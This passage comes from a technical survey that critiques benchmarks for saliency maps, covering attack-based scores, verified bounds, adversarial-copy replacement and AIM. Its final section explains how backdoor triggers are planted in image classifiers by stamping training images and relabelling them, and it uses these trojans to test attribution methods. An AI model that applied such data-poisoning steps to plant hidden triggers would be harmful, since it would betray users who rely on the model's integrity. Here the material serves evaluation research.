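Fel and colleagues also found that Greedy-AS has the best Robustness-$S_r$, but on MNIST its deletion and insertion scores were the worst of the nine methods tested, whereas Hsieh and colleagues had found it best on both. On ImageNet, its insertion score fell from best to worst. The two studies used different networks. Fel and colleagues also ran Greedy-AS with 1,000 subsets per step instead of 5,000, added 10% of the pixels at a time, and tracked probabilities over the whole image, while the original study stopped at 45%. Nobody has established which of these differences matters, so the original paper's good deletion and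 insertion scores are weak support for either Greedy-AS or the benchmark.

Fel and colleagues attribute part of Greedy-AS's lead to the attack, PGD. Greedy-AS uses PGD to choose pixels and the benchmark uses it to score them, so the method may select pixels on which PGD happens to work well. Other pixels might allow an equally small attack that PGD doesn't find.

The same pattern has appeared with language models. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (2021) reports that explanations which do well when words are removed may do poorly on an attack-based criterion. The new methods it proposes, which are based partly on PGD, score highest on that criterion.

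### Verified bounds in place of attacks

EVA addresses failed attacks with verified perturbation analysis, which computes bounds that hold for every change up to a chosen size. It assigns each pixel a range of values and works out, layer by layer, the range that each neuron can take. For example, if $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, then $2x_1-x_2$ must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The simplest version of this calculation ignores that several neurons depend on the same pixels, so the ranges tend to become wider than necessary over many layers.

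Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of allowed changes, $\underline f_c$ the lowest score that the predicted class $c$ can take within it, according to the bounds, and $\overline f_{c'}$ the highest score of another class $c'$. EVA computes an upper bound on what its inventors call the adversarial overlap:

$$\overline{AO}(x,\mathcal{B})=\max_{c'\neq c}\overline f_{c'}(x,\mathcal{B})-\underline f_c(x,\mathcal{B})$$

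If the score for "dog" cannot fall below 3 and no other class can rise above 2, the overlap is 2 − 3 = −1, so no change in $\mathcal{B}$ can alter the predicted class. A failed PGD attack cannot prove this. A positive overlap is inconclusive because the bounds may be too wide.

The importance of a group of pixels $u$ is the amount by which the overlap shrinks when those pixels must keep their original values. With $\mathcal{B}_u$ for the changes that leave $u$ alone, this is

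$$\text{EVA}(x,u,\mathcal{B})=\overline{AO}(x,\mathcal{B})-\overline{AO}(x,\mathcal{B}_u)$$

In the linear example, suppose each feature may change by up to 2. The score can then fall by $2\times(1+4+2)=14$, from 7 to −7. If feature 2 is held fixed, the score can fall only to 1, so the answer cannot change. With the overlap taken as minus the score, EVA gives the three features importances of 2, 8 and 4. The attack ranks them in the same order, so exact bounds remove the uncertainty about failed attacks but still measure sensitivity.

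Fel and colleagues divided each image into a 12 by 12 grid and computed an importance score for each cell. On MNIST, 500 explanations took 1.3 seconds, compared with 335 seconds for Greedy-AS. They also compared four ways of computing the bounds. The tightest bounds scored best on all four measures, but the second-loosest scored slightly worse than the loosest on every measure, for example 0.580 against 0.588 on insertion. Fel and colleagues concluded that tighter bounds give better explanations, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates this conclusion without the exception.

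A more direct check is to compare EVA with a version that samples random changes instead of computing bounds. On MNIST, the sampling version had worse deletion and insertion scores (0.101 and 0.621) than EVA. Its Robustness-$S_r$ was slightly better than EVA's on both MNIST (0.067 against 0.069) and CIFAR-10 (0.022 against 0.025). The guarantee therefore did not improve Robustness-$S_r$, the score closest to what EVA measures.

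Computing bounds through the whole network was impractical for ImageNet, so Fel and colleagues sampled random changes, recorded the range of each of the 4,096 values in the next-to-last layer, and computed bounds only from there on. Sampling can miss extreme values, so this version loses the guarantee. EVA took 6,454 seconds, which was faster than Greedy-AS, but how much faster is unclear because the paper lists the time for 100 Greedy-AS explanations as 18,005 seconds in one table and 180,056 in another.

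The paper also proves a link between EVA and Robustness-$S_r$, assuming that a single smallest attack exists and that the allowed attack size is set to match it. EVA then ranks every pixel that this attack changes above every pixel it leaves unchanged, and the ranking is optimal once all the changed pixels have been selected. In practice, the smallest attack by the $p=2$ measure usually changes almost every pixel at least slightly, so the optimality result usually applies only once almost all pixels have been selected. The proof also uses the exact overlap, which EVA only bounds.

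Verification could help the benchmark more than it helps the maps. If the lower bound on the smallest attack confined to one map's pixels exceeds the PGD upper bound for another's, the first map's pixels certainly require the larger attack. Hsieh and colleagues note that their framework allows verification methods, but their results use only PGD.

### Gradient attacks and gradient maps

PGD follows the gradient, so it may favour gradient-based maps. Hsieh and colleagues were struck by how well the plain gradient did, and suggested that the method benefits from having no replacement value. But Integrated Gradients has one and scored almost the same on ImageNet (46.28 against 45.53).

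The linear case suggests a different reason. For any linear classifier, the smallest attack on a set $S$ has the size

$$\epsilon^*_S=\frac{|\text{score}|}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}w_i^2}}$$

In the example, the smallest attack on features 2 and 3 together is $7/\sqrt{20}$, or about 1.57. Selecting the features with the largest weights makes the attack on them as small as possible and the attack on the rest as large as possible. The weights are the gradient, so no ranking can score better than the plain gradient on either measure. This holds even for an exact attack, so the gradient's advantage comes mainly from the quantity being measured, and a better attack would not remove it.

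Because real networks are not linear, PGD can add a bias of its own. Sundararajan and colleagues criticized the plain gradient using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input does, then stays flat. If the input is 2 and the classifier's answer changes when the output falls below 0.5, lowering the input by just over 1.5 is enough to change the answer. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The benchmark would then treat the feature as hard or impossible to attack, which would match the gradient map's incorrect score of zero. Random starting points may help if some of them land on the slope.

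The experiments are consistent with this concern but don't settle it. When the selected ImageNet pixels were attacked, the methods that use gradients or search for a small change that alters the classifier's answer all beat the random order, while the methods that mask or alter parts of the input did not. In Fel and colleagues' ImageNet results, the plain gradient came third, behind the two methods based on attacks or bounds. Repeating the benchmark with an attack that doesn't use gradients would show how much of this pattern comes from PGD.

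### Sensitivity without use

The most serious objection is that the pixels through which a classifier is easy to fool need not be the important ones. In the linear example, feature 2 is zero and adds nothing to the score, but it is the easiest to attack. The formula also depends on the input only through the total score, so it ranks the features the same way for every input. Such a ranking describes the classifier well but doesn't explain how it reached a particular answer.

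Each BlockMNIST image, introduced by Shah and colleagues, contains a digit and an uninformative pattern. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both, although the networks hardly relied on the pattern. Shah and colleagues also proved that this happens for a very wide network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the dataset. An attack confined to the pattern might well succeed by adding traces of another digit, and Robustness-$S_r$ would then give a better score to a map for marking pixels that had no part in the original answer.

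Hsieh and colleagues regard some of this behaviour as a strength. They consider the empty space beside a 7 important because a stroke there would have changed the answer. This is reasonable for finding out what would change the decision. But a map of all the places where a tumour could have been drawn would not tell a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

Small attacks may also exploit patterns that rarely occur in ordinary photographs. Hsieh and colleagues reply that the regions Greedy-AS selects may still be meaningful, and point to maps that highlight the animals in the pictures, but this again relies on how sensible the maps look.

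Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a bad network on each of several datasets, with accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, for example. Robustness-$S_r$ differed greatly between the two networks, so it reflects how easily a network can be fooled in general. Scores therefore can't be compared across networks, but this is less of a problem when several maps explain the same network. Kiourti and colleagues treat the score as a measure of how stable a map is, which it was not designed to be. Their alternative measures stability by comparing the maps of images to which the network gives similar outputs. They also found the Robustness-$S_r$ benchmark too slow for chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels.

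### Correcting for unusual inputs (OAR)

Attacks can also cause distribution shift. Fang, Liu and colleagues tried to correct for this in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*. Their benchmark, OAR ("OOD-resistant adversarial robustness", where OOD means "out of distribution"), applies to graph neural networks, which classify networks of points and connections, such as molecules. One of their datasets, MNIST-sp, turns each handwritten digit into a graph of small image patches.

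They began with a version of Robustness-$\overline{S_r}$, the smallest number of connections outside the explanation that must change to alter the answer. They found two problems with it. If the explanation is very good, changing the other connections may never alter the answer, in which case the minimum doesn't exist. Attacks also usually find only an approximate minimum, which could make the comparison unfair.

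OAR therefore makes many random changes to connections outside the explanation instead, and measures how far the average probability of the original class moves. The less it moves, the better the explanation. Despite its name, OAR no longer uses an attacker, so it measures the typical effect of a change and can miss a rare change that has a large effect.

Fang and colleagues correct for unusual inputs by taking a weighted average. They train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs graphs, on the original dataset. It reconstructs strange graphs less accurately than familiar ones, so they give each altered graph a weight that falls as its reconstruction error rises. Suppose the original class gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three altered graphs, and the third graph is a molecule that could not exist. The plain average is 0.6. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the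 average is 0.78, much closer to the network's output on realistic inputs.

To test the benchmark, Fang and colleagues used datasets in which the relevant part of each graph is known from how the data were made or from human knowledge. They ranked six explanation methods by how much of the relevant part each recovered, then checked how many of the 15 pairs of methods OAR put in the same order. On MNIST-sp, they report 14 pairs for OAR, 5 for a removal test and 3 for a test that fills in the rest of the graph with a generative model. The paper's table seems to rank some methods incorrectly. The scores printed there give counts of 13, 4 and 4, which leaves OAR just as far ahead. On the other three datasets, OAR matched 14 or 15 pairs, and the older tests matched 10 or 11.

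Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference shows what determines the class in the data, which the network may not have used. They also concede that the correction moves some of the trust from one opaque network to another. Their simplified version, SimOAR, drops the auto-encoder and limits how many connections may change. By the printed scores, it ranked all 15 pairs on MNIST-sp correctly, so the correction may contribute little there. Fang and colleagues argue that the correction matters most for graphs, because adding or deleting a single connection can make a molecule impossible, while a tiny change to a photograph usually leaves it close to the original. They did not test OAR on ordinary photographs.

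## Replacing pixels with adversarial versions of themselves

Robustness-S has to run a new attack for every set of pixels it tests. A related design needs only one attack per image and keeps the curve of an ordinary removal test. An algorithm first attacks the whole image, which gives an adversarial copy $x_{\text{adv}}$. The benchmark then copies pixels from $x_{\text{adv}}$ into the original image $x$, in the order given by the saliency map, and classifies the image after each step. If the mask $M$ is 1 for copied pixels and 0 for the rest, the altered image is

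$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot x_{\text{adv}}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

Every pixel therefore has its own replacement value, which differs from the original by at most $\epsilon$, the attack's limit. If that limit is small, no black patches or sharp-edged holes appear. Researchers read the curve as they would in an ordinary removal test.

A linear classifier with the score $x_1+4x_2+2x_3$ and the input $(5,0,1)$ shows what such a curve measures. FGSM with $\epsilon=1$ lowers each feature by 1, giving $(4,-1,0)$ and reducing the score from 7 to 0. Copying these features into the original input in order of their weights (2, 3, 1) gives scores of 3, 1 and 0. The score falls more slowly, to 6, 4 and 0, when they are copied in order of how much each contributed to the original score (1, 3, 2). For any linear classifier, copying a set $S$ lowers the score by $\epsilon\sum_{i\in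 S}|w_i|$, so no ranking can lower it faster than ranking by the absolute value of the plain gradient. As with Robustness-S, a feature can come first because the classifier is sensitive to it, even if it contributed nothing to the original score.

### Adding the map itself to the image

In an early variant, *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) used the saliency map in place of an attack. They wanted to know whether classifiers that resist noise also have more faithful maps, and they distrusted deletion and insertion because the two gave contradictory results.

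Part of that contradiction arises because low confidence shrinks the area under both the deletion and insertion curves. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) found that adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones on deletion but worse on insertion. The adversarially trained networks were also less confident (0.56 on average for ResNet-50, compared with 0.89 after ordinary training). Across networks, the rank correlation between average confidence and deletion area was 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using either score to compare networks whose confidence differs. The two scores conflicted much less when used to compare attribution methods, since Grad-CAM and RISE were among the best three on both.

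EvalAttAI adds a scaled copy of the map $a$ to the image, step by step, and measures the classifier's accuracy after each step:

$$x_{s+1}=x_s+\varepsilon a,\qquad \varepsilon=0.1$$

Pixels that the map scores highly change most, and those with scores near zero hardly change. The faster the classifier's accuracy falls, the more faithful the map is supposed to be. The control is a map of random noise.

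Nielsen and colleagues tested six attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and three sets of small medical images. They used a standard ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed values. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 84, 70 and 68%, respectively. The table gives each method's rank on that dataset.

| Method | Deletion, standard | Insertion, standard | EvalAttAI, standard | EvalAttAI, noise-trained | EvalAttAI, Bayesian |
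|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times image | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Guided Backprop | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Deletion and insertion give nearly opposite rankings (rank correlation −0.83), while EvalAttAI gives similar rankings for all three classifiers. Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat random noise across the classifiers and datasets. Nielsen and colleagues found no general advantage for robust classifiers. The Bayesian network did best when paired with the plain gradient, which they recommend as the primary attribution method.

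They had expected the plain gradient to win because it works directly on the trained model, but the test practically guarantees that result. As with GOAR, a map scores well for being a good attack, and the gradient is the direction in which the output changes fastest.

The paper describes the maps as gradients of the class score, but the formula adds them to the image, which should make the classifier more confident, not less. In the linear example, adding a tenth of the gradient raises the score from 7 to 9.1, while subtracting it lowers the score to 4.9. The reported falls in accuracy suggest that the experiments used the opposite sign or the gradient of the loss. The formula also doesn't fix the overall size of the map, so doubling all its values would double the change to the image without changing which pixels rank as most important.

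Grad-CAM was bound to do badly because its scores are never negative. Adding the map can therefore only brighten parts of the image, whereas an effective attack brightens some pixels and darkens others. Nielsen and colleagues also computed it on the network's first convolutional layer, although the last is the usual choice.

### Undoing a one-step attack

Nieradzik and colleagues apply FGSM to the whole image, independently of the map. They set $\epsilon=1/255$, so every colour value moves up or down by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Starting from this adversarial copy, they restore the original pixels in the order given by the map and record the probability of the class. A good map should bring the probability back quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. They skip images on which the attack fails.

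They regard deletion as an extreme case of the same procedure. If the limit were 255/255 and the attack darkened every pixel, the adversarial copy would be entirely black.

The experiments paired each of three datasets (ImageNet, the Oxford-IIIT Pet photographs and a collection of chest X-rays) with each of five networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and RepVGG-B0), making 15 pairs. The 16 attribution methods counted in the paper include two control rankings, the Canny edge detector and a map of uniform random numbers. The table shows in how many of the 15 pairs each control finished where it should, along with the results of two further checks.

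| Score | Edge detector second to last | Random map last | Kendall's τ | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 | 2 | 0.236 | 0.648 |
| Insertion on black | 4 | 11 | 0.353 | 0.671 |
| Insertion on blur | 12 | 12 | 0.432 | 0.654 |
| Adversarial copy | 15 | 15 | 0.466 | 0.967 |

The best evidence for the benchmark is that it passed the control test in all 15 cases. Deletion, by contrast, gave the random map a better average score over all pairs than Grad-CAM (0.302 against 0.310, where lower is better). The test shows that a map needs some information about the network to score well, but not that this information is about what the network relied on, since a map of how to fool the network would pass too.

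Kendall's τ measures how consistently a benchmark ranks the methods across datasets and networks. It is the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, averaged over all the rankings. With 16 maps there are 120 pairs, so a τ of 0.466 means that two rankings typically agree on about 88 of them, only slightly more than the 86 or so for insertion on a blurred image.

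The controls may account for all of that lead. They always ranked in the last two places, so the rankings agree on 29 of the 120 pairs because of the controls alone. If the τ values include the controls, as the paper's description suggests, the rankings agree on only about 59 of the 91 pairs of real attribution methods, a τ of about 0.3. The rankings are therefore somewhat similar, but the best method on one network could still do poorly on another.

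Monotonicity is the share of steps on which the probability moves in the expected direction. The high value follows largely from the test's design, though Nieradzik and colleagues treat it as a sign that distribution shift is no longer a problem. FGSM moves every pixel in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, so undoing any of these moves should raise the probability, and the curve should rise even if the order is random. A smooth curve shows that the classifier doesn't react erratically, which is an advantage over deletion, but it is little evidence of which map is better.

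SmoothGrad ranked first on average, with a score of 0.562, followed by the plain gradient with 0.544. GradCAM++ was third with 0.496, and the edge detector scored 0.315. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient took the top two places on each of the three datasets. Nieradzik and colleagues call SmoothGrad the best map currently available, although it did worse than a random order in ROAR. The linear example suggests why gradient-based methods do so well here. A change of one level is small enough for the network to behave almost linearly, and in that case restoring a pixel recovers an amount proportional to its gradient.

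To see whether a stronger attack would change the result, they repeated all the experiments with PGD. The attack succeeded on every chest X-ray, up from 95.80% with FGSM, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same, so failed attacks can't explain the result. Switching to PGD is a weak test of the rest of the design, because PGD also follows the gradient and could still change each value by only one level. When they raised this limit instead, the curves became less monotonic.

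Their last check varies the amount of noise SmoothGrad adds to the image. The setting whose map looked best to them scored best on the benchmark, while one whose map had visible grid patterns scored best on deletion. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, the benchmark's agreement with human visual judgment is evidence only of plausibility.

### Adversarial Information Masking

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) built on this idea with Adversarial Information Masking (AIM), which they tested on sounds and brain recordings as well as images. AIM makes the adversarial copy with ten steps of PGD. They choose the limit $\epsilon$ so that replacing every value lowers accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, which makes the attack much more destructive than it needs to be to succeed on a single image.

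The benchmark copies adversarial values into the input in both removal orders. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy on intact inputs, $A_{\text{all}}$ the accuracy when everything has been replaced, and $A^M_k$ and $A^L_k$ the accuracies after step $k$ with the most and the least relevant values first. Over $K$ steps, the three scores are

$$\text{AOC}=\frac1K\sum_k\frac{A_0-A^M_k}{A_0-A_{\text{all}}},\quad \text{ABC}=\frac1K\sum_k\frac{A^L_k-A^M_k}{A_0-A_{\text{all}}},\quad \text{AUC}=\frac1K\sum_k\frac{A^L_k-A_{\text{all}}}{A_0-A_{\text{all}}}$$

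Higher scores are better on all three metrics. AOC is higher when accuracy falls quickly as the most relevant values are replaced first, AUC is higher when accuracy falls slowly as the least relevant values are replaced first, and ABC measures the gap between the two curves. Suppose accuracy is 0.8 on intact images and 0.1 after full replacement, and at one step it is 0.3 with the most relevant values replaced first and 0.7 with the least relevant replaced first. That step contributes 0.71 to AOC, 0.86 to AUC and 0.57 to ABC.

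The formulas for the three scores imply that ABC always equals AOC plus AUC minus 1, so the scores provide only two independent measurements. Hsieh, Fang and Wei still count agreement between all three in AIM's favour.

They compared AIM with zeros and with a version of ROAD's interpolation adapted to each kind of data. The image experiments used ImageNet, the Oxford pets dataset and brain MRI scans, each with ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and RepVGG-B0. The table shows the average ABC for some of the methods.

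| Method | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-CAM++ | 0.538 | 0.581 | 0.536 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.533 | 0.596 | 0.555 |
| Score-CAM | 0.522 | 0.569 | 0.535 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.404 | 0.458 | 0.348 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.430 | 0.394 |
| Plain gradient | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.314 |
| Random map | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |

SmoothGrad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM++ that averages over noisy copies of the image, scored best on images under AIM. Grad-CAM scored best under the other two replacements. Hsieh, Fang and Wei take such differences as evidence that the replacement affects conclusions about faithfulness. For images, this evidence is thin, because SmoothGrad-CAM++ leads Grad-CAM by 0.005 under AIM, while the scores vary by about 0.1 between datasets and networks. Under all three replacements, the Grad-CAM family scored well above the methods that compute gradients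 at the pixels.

The differences are larger for sounds and brain recordings, where AIM often rates maps higher if they ignore the sign of each score. For sound waves, the plain gradient had an ABC of 0.007 with its signs and 0.261 without them. This happens because PGD moves each value in whichever direction raises the loss, so values with large negative gradients help the attack as much as those with large positive gradients. A signed ranking puts these at opposite ends, so both removal orders do similar damage. AIM's higher ratings for unsigned maps may therefore reflect how attacks work more than what the classifier relied on.

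### A random map and two removal orders

Hsieh, Fang and Wei used two tests to compare the replacements. The first checks whether a random map has an ABC close to zero. A random map contains no information about importance, so removing its top values or its bottom values should have the same effect on average.

AIM passes, with random ABC values between 0.000 and 0.003 for every kind of data. Replacing data with zeros works equally well on images and sounds, with values between −0.001 and 0.003. It does worse only on brain recordings, where the random ABC reaches 0.126 when the test replaces stretches of time.

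The test also probably can't detect a bad replacement. Reversing a random order gives another random order, so the expected gap is zero even if the replacement is a black patch that ruins every prediction. A large gap more likely comes from averaging too few random maps, or from treating the top and bottom of the ranking differently. In the worst case for zeros, the paper reports an AOC of 0.521 and an AUC of 0.460 for the random map. By its own formulas, the ABC should then be about −0.02, not 0.126. The reported advantage of AIM over zeros depends on figures like these.

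The second test asks whether both removal orders rank the attribution methods in the same way, as ROAD's inventors had done. Hsieh, Fang and Wei computed the rank correlation in 48 settings, each a combination of dataset, network and type of feature, and counted which replacement had the highest:

| Data | Settings | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Audio | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
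| Brain recordings | 27 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 48 | 30 | 10 | 8 |

AIM has a clear lead overall, but it led in only five of the nine image settings. Interpolation was more consistent on ImageNet for all three networks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82 versus 0.49 to 0.61 for AIM. AIM was more consistent in all three brain MRI settings. Zeros had a negative correlation in six of the nine image settings, so the two orders tended to contradict each other. For ordinary photographs, these results give a good reason to avoid zeros but no clear reason to prefer AIM to interpolation.

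### When only part of an attack is copied

Hsieh, Fang and Wei's results for images conflict sharply with those of Nieradzik and colleagues. Under AIM, SmoothGrad-CAM++ came first and the plain gradient seventh of eight. In the earlier study, the plain gradient came second and SmoothGrad-CAM++ eleventh of the 14 real methods. The studies have two datasets and three types of network in common, and both copy pixels from an adversarial version of the image, so the details of the design evidently matter a great deal.

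One likely reason is the strength of the attack. For a small change $\delta$ confined to a set $S$, the effect on the loss is approximately

$$\sum_{i\in S} g_i\delta_i+\frac12\sum_{a,b\in S}H_{ab}\,\delta_a\delta_b$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$ and $H_{ab}$ measures how a change at one pixel alters the effect of a change at another. The first sum treats pixels separately and grows in proportion to $\epsilon$. The second describes how they work together and grows with $\epsilon^2$. With changes of one level, the first sum probably dominates, which favours gradient maps. With a stronger attack, cooperation between pixels matters more. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) uses the same kind of approximation to analyse such cooperation, and notes that the parts of a multi-step attack do not work independently.

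Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, illustrate this with two altered pixels that have no effect separately but together form part of a curve that fools the network. They measure the cooperation as the effect of a group of altered pixels minus the sum of the pixels' individual effects.

This is a problem for AIM because PGD chooses all the changes together, assuming that all of them will be present. Suppose an attack lowers the score by 1 if only pixel A changes, by 1 if only B changes, and by 8 if both do. If a map ranks A first and B last, A will seem unimportant until the last step. Maps with compact patches may have an advantage because they copy neighbouring pixels together and keep local patterns intact, while scattered maps break them up. That could explain why the Grad-CAM family did so well under AIM, though the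 two studies also differ in other ways. For example, AIM tracks accuracy, while Nieradzik and colleagues track probability.

Nielsen and colleagues had already objected to an earlier benchmark, c-Eval, on the grounds that attacks are designed for the whole image, so applying one to only some pixels "breaks the continuity". This objection doesn't apply to c-Eval as defined. *c-Eval* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) keeps the pixels that the explanation selects fixed and searches for the smallest attack on all the others, so the attack is designed for exactly the pixels it may change, as in Robustness-S. The objection does apply to the later benchmarks, which use pieces of an attack made for the whole image.

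How much harm this does is unclear. On images, the random map had an AOC of 0.527 under AIM, so even scattered copies of part of the attack caused much of the total loss of accuracy. But scattered copies may not keep the same share of the attack's strength as compact copies of equal size. Running a fresh attack on each selected set, with the same limit, and comparing the resulting ranking with AIM's would help to show whether they do. This would take far more computation, which the single attack was meant to avoid.

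Ordinary masking has a similar difficulty, since pixels can duplicate or reinforce each other's evidence. In *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024) restored patches to a blank image, choosing each one for its effect when combined with the patches already visible. With 4% of the patches visible, accuracy reached 90%, compared with 25% when they ranked patches by their individual Shapley values, which average a patch's effect over many combinations. In masking, these combined effects come from how the classifier uses the photograph, but when only some pixels are replaced with adversarial versions, some of the combined effects come from the attack.

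### Is an adversarial copy a normal image?

Nieradzik and colleagues argue that their altered images stay close to the training data. The alteration hardly changes the histogram of pixel values, and its effect is no larger than that of raising the brightness by one level. Because training often includes brightness changes, they conclude that similar images have probably occurred in training.

The histogram can't settle this, because it records how many pixels have each value but not where they are. Raising the brightness of every pixel by one level rarely changes a classifier's answer. The adversarial copy changes each pixel by the same amount and does change the answer, so the arrangement must be unusual in a way that affects the network's output. Nieradzik and colleagues note that many patterns of one-level changes don't change the output. The copy looks normal to people and is close to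 the original in pixel values, but it belongs to a very small and carefully selected group of images.

The design removes one kind of distribution shift, the holes and sharp edges left by ordinary pixel removal, but it introduces patterns selected because they mislead the classifier. AIM probably does this to a greater degree, since its limit must be large enough to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

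Later papers, including AIM and *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), have taken up the idea with little dispute. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* cites Nieradzik and colleagues as showing that careless pixel removal distorts insertion and deletion rankings, and it describes the adversarial images as more realistic. Neither paper tests that description against the objection that the images were made to mislead the network.

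### Consistency as a criterion

Both benchmarks rely heavily on consistency, because nobody knows the correct ranking of explanation methods for an ordinary classifier. A ranking that changes with every network is also of little use to somebody choosing a method for a new one. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) surveyed earlier studies and found that they used few datasets and networks, chose widely different settings, and mostly ignored whether their rankings would hold elsewhere.

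Measurement theory, which psychologists use to assess their tests, separates reliability from validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when repeated, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to. A benchmark that ranked the methods alphabetically would be perfectly consistent, with a τ of 1, but not valid. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) applies this distinction to measures of explanations. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) proposes a scheme based on psychological testing to check the reliability of scores for saliency maps.

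The two benchmarks also require more than reliability in this sense. A reliable measurement gives the same result when repeated on the same classifier, but Nieradzik and colleagues compare different classifiers and datasets. They expect similar rankings because attribution methods are meant to be general. A method may still be more faithful for some networks than for others, as Shah and colleagues' results with adversarially trained networks suggest for the plain gradient, and a good benchmark should then change its ranking. AIM's comparison of removal orders has the same weakness, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant features than relevant ones. Hsieh, Fang and Wei accept that a stable evaluation can still be biased, and point out that interpolation can produce consistent rankings because it leaves some of the original evidence in place.

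A biased benchmark can also produce consistent results across datasets. If it favors maps that show sensitivity to small changes, gradient maps will do well on chest X-rays, pets and ImageNet, whatever the networks relied on. SmoothGrad's first place on all three datasets could be due to this bias or to SmoothGrad being the most faithful method.

Selecting benchmarks for consistency could even favour the less informative ones. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) tested the reliability of many measures of explanation quality, and measures of faithfulness did notably worse than other kinds. The paper suggests this may be because they are sensitive to settings. It advises against dropping them, because simpler measures such as complexity are easy to compute but may be less informative about how the explanation relates to the model.

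*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) checked six measures against an order known in advance. It added more and more noise to explanations and recorded how often each measure preferred the intact version, across 13 datasets. Choosing at random would be right half the time. Complexity and sparseness tended to score the degraded explanations better, an error that a test of consistency alone would not have caught.

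## Testing the benchmarks with planted triggers and against each other

A benchmark can give consistent results and still favour the wrong maps. To detect this, researchers need a classifier whose cues they know, such as the one that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained to recognise wolves by snow. In later studies, researchers plant a more precise cue by training a classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in a picture. They then check whether saliency maps mark the trigger. Other researchers compare existing benchmarks with one another, which works for any classifier but provides no correct answer to check the benchmarks against.

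### Stamped squares

The technique comes from computer security, where researchers call such a hidden response a backdoor or trojan. An attacker stamps the trigger on some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained network still classifies most ordinary photographs correctly, but it predicts the target class when the trigger is present.

*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) used trojans to test attribution methods. In its opening example, a yellow square makes a network classify a photograph of a harvester as a "tench", a kind of fish. A faithful map for "tench" should mark the square, but the map shown in the paper marks the hay.

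They trained 36 networks of this kind, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half responded to a single grey square that was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half responded to eight triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape, each with its own target class. The trigger was either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. They tested seven attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs.

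To score a map, they ran an edge detector over it and drew the smallest rectangle that contained all the edges. The overlap score is the area shared by this rectangle and the trigger, divided by the total area they cover. The recovery rate is how often the network gave the correct class after everything inside the rectangle was replaced with the pixels of the unstamped photograph. Each cell below gives the overlap, then the recovery rate. Higher is better for both.

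| Network and grey square | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 60 pixels, corner | 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.43 / 0.60 |
| VGG-16, 60 pixels, random position | 0.47 / 0.84 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.70 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.42 / 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, 20 pixels, corner | 0.26 / 0.56 | 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.82 | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.57 / 0.97 |
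| AlexNet, 60 pixels, random position | 0.74 / 0.98 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.42 / 0.64 |

No method performed best in every test. Occlusion did far worse on VGG-16 when the square trigger moved from the corner to random positions. Lin and colleagues attribute this to occlusion's fixed grid of patches, which fails to capture a randomly placed trigger.

LIME had the best recovery rate on 22 of the 36 networks, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it alone uncovers the entire trigger. Judging by the overlap scores, LIME may have done well because its rectangles were too large. When the triggers differed in shape and were in the corner, its recovery rate was 100% on all three types of network, but its overlap was only 0.17 or 0.18. If LIME's rectangle contained the whole trigger, the rectangle was nearly six times as large as the trigger. The recovery rate has the same weakness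 as Average Drop, because a rectangle around the whole picture would restore the photograph completely. Grad-CAM also had perfect recovery and poor overlap on ResNet-50.

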